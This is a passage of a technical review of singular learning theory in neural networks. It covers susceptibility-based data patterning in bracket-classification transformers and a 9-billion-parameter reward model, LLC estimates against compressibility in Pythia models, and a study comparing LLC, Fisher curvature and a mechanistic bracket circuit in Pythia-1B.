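The second experiment is harder to explain without the theory. Small transformers learn to decide whether a sequence of up to 40 brackets is correctly nested. For example, "(())" is correctly nested, but "))((" is not, even though it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The training data contain no sequences like "))((", so a network can classify every training example correctly either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. Li and colleagues had shown in 2025 that networks trained on this task learn one rule or the other, depending partly on their random starting weights.

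Testing a network on the excluded sequences shows which rule it has learned. A network that checks the nesting rejects them and scores near 1, while one that only counts accepts them and scores near 0.

Both rules fit the training data, so the free energy formula implies that a Bayesian learner prefers the one with the lower LLC. To find examples that would raise one rule's LLC more than the other's, Wang and Murfet estimated susceptibilities on 1,024 training examples and compared the three networks that scored highest on the excluded sequences with the three that scored lowest. Under simplifying assumptions, the pseudoinverse solution is to weight each example by the difference between the two groups' susceptibilities.

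Two types of sequence stood out. "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, and should make the nesting rule more complex. "Almost equal" sequences should make the counting rule more complex. They have two more brackets of one kind than the other, and closing brackets outnumber opening ones for at least as much of the sequence as opening brackets outnumber closing ones. The researchers generated about 19,000 new incorrect sequences of each type and replaced many of the original incorrect sequences with several copies of the new ones. They then trained 100 networks on each of the three data sets.

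| Training data | Mean score on the excluded sequences | LLC of existing networks on these data |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 | Used for comparison |
| More "almost nested" sequences | 0.004 | Higher for nesting, nearly unchanged for counting |
| More "almost equal" sequences | 0.497 | Lower for both, especially for nesting |

Both changes moved the networks in the intended direction, and with "almost nested" sequences all 100 learned to count. Both rules classify the examples that produced these shifts identically, so the examples don't show which rule is correct. Wang and Murfet think the first change had a larger effect because "almost nested" sequences are rare in the original data, about 500 in 100,000 random sequences compared with 3,700 of the other type.

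The LLC column confirms the explanation for the first change but not for the second. The "almost equal" sequences should have raised the LLC of the counting rule but lowered it. The LLC of the nesting rule fell further, so the networks still shifted towards nesting, as the theory would predict from the measured values. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change, which replaced about two thirds of the incorrect sequences, was too large for a method based on infinitesimal changes. Another possible reason is that the susceptibility omits part of the change in the LLC, as in the two-weight model, so it can give the wrong direction even for a tiny change in the data.

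The researchers also departed from the formula when they chose the "almost equal" sequences. The most extreme examples at that end were correctly nested sequences with no obvious common feature, so they used the incorrect sequences, which were nearly as extreme and easier to describe.

Each type of sequence may also just train the skill required by one of the rules, an explanation that doesn't involve the LLC. To reject an "almost nested" sequence, a network has to get the count exactly right, but these sequences don't train it to spot closing brackets that come too early. In an "almost equal" sequence, the counts are nearly the same but closing brackets often come too early, so checking for that works well. Someone who thought about near misses might have chosen similar examples without measuring anything. One could test this by comparing susceptibilities with a person's choices, or with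 examples picked by their loss in the two groups of networks.

### Whether singularities and scale matter

Susceptibilities can be defined for any posterior, and they work perfectly in the two-weight model even though it has no singularities. This fits Vaintrob's view that such experiments measure thermodynamic quantities. Elliott and Murfet argue that susceptibilities are more closely linked to the higher-order geometry of the loss. For a regular minimum, they calculate how the average excess loss responds to a single example and find two leading terms. The first compares the curvature of the loss on that example with the curvature of the average loss. The second depends on the third derivatives of the average loss. They set the first term aside because it averages to zero over the data, and conclude that the structured responses in Baker and colleagues' model are direct evidence of nonzero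 third derivatives.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because every susceptibility averages to zero over the data by definition, and a term with a zero average can still differ from one example to the next. In the two-weight model, the responses of u and v separate the two kinds of example even though all third derivatives are zero. Nonzero third derivatives also wouldn't make a model singular.

Singularities provide a practical reason for using covariances, because older methods estimate the influence of a training example by inverting the Hessian, which is impossible if the loss has flat directions, while the covariance remains well defined. Repeating the patterning experiments with the Gaussian noise that Gordon and colleagues used as a control could test whether the geometry helps to choose data. If the data chosen that way worked equally well, the shape of the posterior would not be needed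 to explain the success.

The method also requires knowing which structure to target. In both experiments, the researchers already had trained networks containing the structures they wanted to promote or suppress. Wang and Murfet hope patterning could eventually make undesirable solutions, such as seeking power, more complex and therefore less likely to form, but developers would first have to identify such a solution inside a network.

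Cost is a smaller obstacle. Baker and colleagues report spending about $5,000 to measure the susceptibilities of all 384 attention heads in one checkpoint of a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Choosing training data requires susceptibility values for far more tokens, and Wang and Murfet suggest training a second network to predict them. The largest model in Wang and Murfet's patterning experiments has 3 million parameters.

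## Tests in larger pretrained language models

For most of the experiments described so far, researchers trained small networks themselves and could repeat the training. Larger language models are too expensive for that, so researchers can instead use the open models released with *Pythia* (2023), by Stella Biderman and colleagues. These models share an architecture and were trained on the same text in the same order, so size is the main difference between them. The release also includes checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. The model with a billion parameters has 154 checkpoints, at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every thousand steps up to 143,000.

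The true learning coefficients of these models are unknown, so researchers test LLC estimates against something else they can measure, such as how far a model can be compressed or which of its parts do a particular job.

### Compression and the LLC

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle of minimum description length, which rates a model by how few bits it takes to send a data set using that model. The sender first transmits the model and then the data, in a code that gives short codewords to outcomes to which the model assigns high probability. Describing the model more precisely takes more bits but reduces the number needed for the data.

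They prove that, for n independent samples, some code of this kind exceeds the ideal message length by only λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a bounded term. This is the complexity penalty in Watanabe's free energy formula. It follows from the volume law in the same way, because a model's codeword has length equal to minus the logarithm of the share of weight space that gives nearly the same predictions.

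A less formal argument connects this to quantisation, the common practice of storing weights with fewer bits. If a model has d weights on a grid with spacing h, each grid cell has volume h^d. For the loss to rise by at most ε, the cell around the trained solution should fit into a region with a volume of about ε^λ. Equating the two volumes gives

bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε).

(A cube can have the right volume and still not fit into a narrow valley, so this is only a rough guide.)

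Urdshals and colleagues tested the idea on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints between steps 2,000 and 90,000. They rounded every weight to one of a set of evenly spaced values and looked for the fewest values that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5. They also damaged the models in other ways.

| Change to the model | Relation to the estimated LLC |
|---|---|
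| Rounding, over the range of values that harms the loss least | The number of values needed rises almost linearly with the LLC (R² of 0.98 or more over selected checkpoints) |
| Rounding, over a range set by the largest weight | Also rises, but fits a line less well |
| Replacing weight matrices with matrices of lower rank | Models with a higher LLC are mostly less compressible, but the curve flattens late in training for the largest model |
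| Noise in proportion to each weight | Models with a higher LLC mostly tolerate less noise |
| The same noise on every weight | No simple relation |
| Removing random attention heads, then retraining | Results too irregular to compare |

The straight line is less informative than it looks, because the LLC and the number of values needed both rise during training. Plotting the number of values against the training step gives much the same curves, so any quantity that grew steadily with training would have fitted well. In addition, the formula predicts a linear relation for the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of values, but the line is for the number of values itself.

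The size of the effect is a bigger problem. At a tolerance of 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so the formula gives λ/d bits per weight. The estimated LLCs are in the hundreds, so a model with a billion weights would need less than a millionth of a bit per weight. Even the largest possible coefficient, d/2, would give only half a bit per weight. The number of bits a real model needs must therefore depend mostly on terms that the formula omits. Urdshals and colleagues themselves list such low LLC values among the serious problems with current estimates.

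Curvature alone would make the two quantities rise together. Rounding to a grid with spacing Δ gives each weight an error with a variance of about Δ²/12. If the loss is quadratic, it therefore rises by Δ²/24 times the trace of the Hessian. The LLC estimates used nβ = 30 and a localisation strength of 300, so they too largely measure the trace, much like the estimates for attention heads in the two-layer model. (In this approximation, the number of values needed grows like the square root of the estimate, so it doesn't explain the straight line.)

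Urdshals and colleagues argue that degeneracy, rather than curvature, is the main influence on compressibility. Their theorem supports this in the limit of infinite data, but their experiments don't support it because they never compare the LLC with the trace.

### Removing a bias from a reward model

Patterning, a method of choosing training data using susceptibilities, had worked only in models with up to 3 million parameters. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied it to a reward model with 9 billion parameters. Reward models tend to give high scores to long and heavily formatted answers. In open datasets of human preferences, people prefer the longer answer in 56 to 63 per cent of cases, and models trained on these datasets amplify this mild preference.

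The RM-Bench benchmark measures the bias with pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. The correct answer is longer or more elaborately formatted in "easy" pairs, the incorrect answer is longer or more elaborately formatted in "hard" pairs, and the styles match in "normal" pairs. The researchers trained Google's Gemma 2 on about 75,000 preference pairs and estimated how giving each training pair more weight would change the loss on easy, normal and hard comparisons. They set a target of higher loss on the easy comparisons and lower loss on the hard ones, used the pseudoinverse to calculate a weight for every training pair, and trained the model again. About 5 per cent of the training pairs received negative weights, so the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs.

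| RM-Bench pairs | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| Hard, chat questions | 29.9% | 65.9% |
| Hard, programming questions | 29.1% | 29.4% |
| Easy, safety questions that deserve an answer | 96.3% | 52.2% |

The model relies less on style than before, but the benefit is very uneven. The collapse in the last row involves questions that should be answered, where the wrong response is often a short refusal. A model that has learned to count length against a response may prefer that refusal. Wang and colleagues found that a small class of training pairs largely accounted for the drop, and confirmed this by intervening on those pairs. They then set separate targets for each subject, which reduced the overall loss on easy pairs but raised accuracy on hard pairs by 10.2 points instead of 14.2.

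Weights calculated from length alone, on the same scale, did far worse. They made the model better on hard pairs than on easy ones and reduced accuracy much more on a second benchmark. The earlier patterning experiments had not included a comparison with a simple rule like this. The original weights for the training pairs also reduced the bias in Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters without being recalculated, and they partly worked for a Llama model. They evidently reflect something about the data, not just one model's trained parameters.

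The researchers took the targets from RM-Bench and also used it to choose the strength of the change, so the gain of 14.2 points is not a result on unseen questions. They also consulted the second benchmark when choosing the strength. The success doesn't show that singularities matter, because susceptibilities also work without them.

### A bracket circuit found by interventions

The most thorough test of the LLC in a pretrained model is in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, by Ethan Ji, Wei Wang and Yizhou Sun (November 2026). They first worked out how Pythia-1B matches brackets without using geometry, and then checked whether the geometry fit that explanation.

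The model receives a string of nested brackets of four types and has to predict the next closing bracket, which must match the most recent bracket still open. The standard algorithm uses a list called a stack, adding an entry for each opening bracket and removing the latest entry for each closing one. Pythia-1B learned the task only partially, from ordinary text and code. Its top prediction is correct at 59.5 per cent of the scored positions. In most of its errors, it predicts an opening bracket, which is usually legal there too. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranks the right one first at 86 per cent of positions.

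Pythia-1B has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and an MLP, a block that processes each position separately. Ji and colleagues ablated each of these 144 components. They used path patching and linear probes, which test whether one can read a quantity off the network's internal signals, to assign roles to 26 of them:

1. The MLP and all eight heads of the first layer encode the current bracket.
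2. The MLPs of the next five layers, with three heads, update the stack.
3. Five heads in later layers read off which type of bracket has to close next.
4. The MLP of the twelfth layer converts that type into a closing bracket.
5. The MLPs of the last three layers adjust the final prediction.

They also found 24 directions in which the second group writes the contents of the stack. Removing these directions from that group's output reduced accuracy on new strings from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent, while removing the same number of random directions left it between 58 and 63 per cent. This is strong evidence for the circuit, but the components' roles changed during training. On a simpler version of the task, one head in the eighth layer helped early on, but by step 32,000 the model did better without it.

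### The trace, the count and the quartic term

Ji and colleagues measured the geometry by changing the weights of one component at a time and calculating the divergence between the model's original and new predictions. They scaled each change to the typical size of the weights being changed. Every checkpoint is an exact minimum of this divergence, which avoids the false readings that a leftover slope in the loss produces during training.

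If the changes are random with standard deviation r, the average divergence is

A r² + B r⁴ + smaller terms.

The odd powers vanish because every change is as likely as its opposite. A is half the Fisher trace, which is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. B, the quartic coefficient, is positive if the divergence rises faster than a parabola and negative if more slowly. For a single weight with a divergence of 2u² + 5u⁴, A is 2 and B is 15, because the fourth power of a standard normal variable averages 3. At r = 0.1, the quadratic term contributes 0.02 and the quartic term 0.0015.

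The count of constrained directions is the value of the quadratic formula when τr² is very large, where τ is the sampler's nβ. Ji and colleagues mainly use τr² = 1,000,000, so every direction with a curvature well above one millionth contributes one half, however steep it is. A component with one direction of curvature 100 has the same trace as one with 100 directions of curvature 1, but their counts are 0.5 and 50. Doubling all the curvatures doubles the trace but hardly changes the count. Of these quantities, the count comes closest to what a learning coefficient is supposed to measure.

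### How well geometry and mechanism agree

At the final checkpoint, Ji and colleagues ranked each component by its estimated LLC and by how much the predictions changed when they set its output to zero. The rank correlation was 0.64 overall, 0.80 among the MLPs alone and 0.51 among the attention heads.

On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16, and among the heads it was slightly negative. That sample had only 177 scored brackets, compared with about 5,500 in the artificial strings, and the researchers had not identified the circuit on such text. The correlation also depends on the choice of units, as the quadratic formula implies. When the researchers gave every weight the same absolute amount of noise, which also changed the overall scale, the correlations were 0.86 for the artificial strings and 0.56 for natural text.

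They then tested whether a component's geometry and its importance change at the same time. For each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, they calculated the changes in a geometric quantity and in the effect of ablation. They ranked both, removed what they could predict from changes in the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step, and correlated what was left. For every quantity except the trace, they also removed the influence of the trace. The table gives the median of the resulting partial rank correlation over components.

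| Geometric quantity | All 144 components | The 26 in the circuit | The other 118 | Against the model's median ablation effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Quartic coefficient | −0.07 | 0.02 | −0.09 | not reported |
| Sensitivity to scaling the output | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.12 |

The last column pairs each component's geometry with the typical ablation effect across the whole model instead of the component's own effect. This barely changes the correlation for the trace, so the trace mostly follows a trend that all the components share, and a correlation of 0.51 greatly overstates how much it reveals about any one of them. The trace still carries some information specific to each component, since the correlation falls to 0.26 when each trace is paired with the ablation effect of another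 component chosen at random.

The count is more specific to each component, but it nearly fails where the mechanism is known. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component becomes more important by acting more strongly along directions that are already constrained, which raises the trace but not the count. This explanation is plausible, but it is a problem for the research programme, which aims to use a measure of effective dimension to detect when a circuit forms.

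The sensitivity in the last row is the curvature of the divergence when a component's output is multiplied by a number close to one. Ablation multiplies the output by zero, so the two experiments are nearly the same and a high correlation is expected. Controlling for this sensitivity leaves almost no association between the trace and ablation (0.07).

Measuring one component at a time also misses redundancy. At step 32,000, removing all eight heads of the first layer together lowered the model's preference for the correct bracket by 2.80, while the effects of removing them one by one added up to only 0.08. Changes in the sum of the heads' Fisher traces tracked the sum of their individual effects (0.71) but not their joint effect (0.03).

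### Whether the LLC adds anything to curvature

Ji and colleagues found that, for Pythia-1B, LLC estimates measured only curvature within a limited neighbourhood of the trained weights. Where that holds, researchers could get the same information from the Fisher matrix or the Hessian, without singular learning theory.

The neighbourhood was defined by its effect on the model. Within it, the divergence must stay below 0.02, accuracy may change by at most 2 percentage points, and similar limits apply to the loss and the weights. When the random changes were 2.5 per cent of the weights' typical size, the average divergence matched its quadratic approximation to within 0.04 per cent at the median. At the final checkpoint, ranking the components by LLC estimate gave almost the same order as ranking them by Fisher trace, with a correlation of 0.997. This was inevitable because the quadratic formula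 is nearly proportional to the trace at the settings used (τr² = 10). At higher τ, the estimate becomes a count that is also determined by the curvatures. At τr² = 10,000, the quartic term added a median of 0.032 per cent.

The count also does not level off as the temperature changes, as Vaintrob had said of LLC estimates in general. In Pythia-1B, the quadratic part of the estimate grows by a factor of about 4 when τr² rises from 100,000 to a million, and by more than 6 for each of the next two tenfold increases. No gap separates the large curvatures from the small ones, so raising τ keeps adding directions to the count, and no value in this range stands out as the learning coefficient.

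The results of standard samplers do depend on more than curvature, because the samplers leave the neighbourhood altogether. Ji and colleagues ran SGLD with a localisation strength of 100 and the theorem's value of nβ. The weights ended a median distance of three times their typical size from their starting point with the smaller of two step sizes, and nearly seven times with the larger. No chain ended in the region where the predictions are preserved. With the smaller step size, the estimate was negative in at least 21 of 24 cases, because the gradient steps had in effect trained the model on the sampling data.

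The settings first used to survey all the components had a lower nβ and a much weaker pull towards the trained weights. With these settings, letting the whole model vary at the final checkpoint raised its loss from 1.4 to 10.6, about what it would get by guessing at random from its entire vocabulary. Keeping a chain inside the region would have required a localisation strength of about 700,000, at which the loss has no noticeable influence on the sampler.

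These results cast doubt on earlier LLC estimates at this scale, but they don't show that any particular estimate is wrong. The test used plain SGLD, whereas Urdshals and colleagues used a version that adapts its step size to each weight, so nobody knows whether their chains stayed close enough to the trained weights.

The study examined an estimate, and the true coefficient may still differ from any count of curved directions. Suppose a component has one direction in which the loss is ½u² and another in which it is 0.0001v⁴. Its coefficient is 1/2 + 1/4, so a third of it comes from a direction without curvature. In the calculation at τr² = 10,000, where r was 0.0125, the second direction would add only about 0.1 per cent to the estimate. A small quartic term therefore doesn't rule out degenerate directions that matter in the limit. But if degeneracy appears only at such fine resolution,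 existing estimates haven't measured it, and it probably has little influence on a network trained on a realistic amount of data.

Redundant components provide a better argument for measuring the learning coefficient. Ji and colleagues give the example of an output a + b − ab with both weights equal to 1. Setting either weight to zero leaves the output at 1, while setting both to zero changes it to 0. If u and v are the changes in the two weights, the squared error is u²v². Every second derivative is zero at the trained solution, so neither curvature nor single ablations show that the weights matter. The joint learning coefficient does show this, with a value of 1/2 and multiplicity 2. The example is plausible because language models contain backup heads that take over when another head fails.

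The evidence for such effects in Pythia-1B is slight. For 43 pairs of circuit components, Ji and colleagues measured how much changing one component alters the network's response to the other, beyond what the Fisher matrix captures. They compared this with the part of the effect of ablating both components that their separate effects don't explain. Across checkpoints, the partial rank correlations on three fresh sets of strings were between 0.14 and 0.16, compared with about 0.05 for control pairs. The measure therefore provides a little information beyond curvature, but it was designed to detect interactions and is not the LLC.

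Whether an LLC estimate reflects "only curvature" also depends on whether that means the trace or the full set of curvatures. The trace and the LLC estimate both summarize the curvatures, but the LLC estimate gives less weight to the steepest directions. In modular addition, the LLC fell to a plateau after grokking while the trace rose, and in the two-layer language model, the LLC curves showed a stage boundary that the trace did not. These differences are a good practical reason to estimate an LLC, but the full set of curvatures might reproduce them, and neither experiment included a check for this. Evaluating the loss and its quadratic approximation on the same samples, as Ji and colleagues did, would settle this for each network.

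Their own results come from one model, one training run and one artificial task. A second set of strings gave nearly the same correlations, so the result is not an accident of the inputs, though it could still be peculiar to the model. Neighbouring checkpoints of a single run are also far from independent. The task limits the conclusions too, because Pythia-1B learns to match brackets gradually and never very well. Singular learning theory makes its most distinctive predictions about abrupt changes from one solution to another, and a skill that improves slowly over 143,000 steps gives little chance to observe one.
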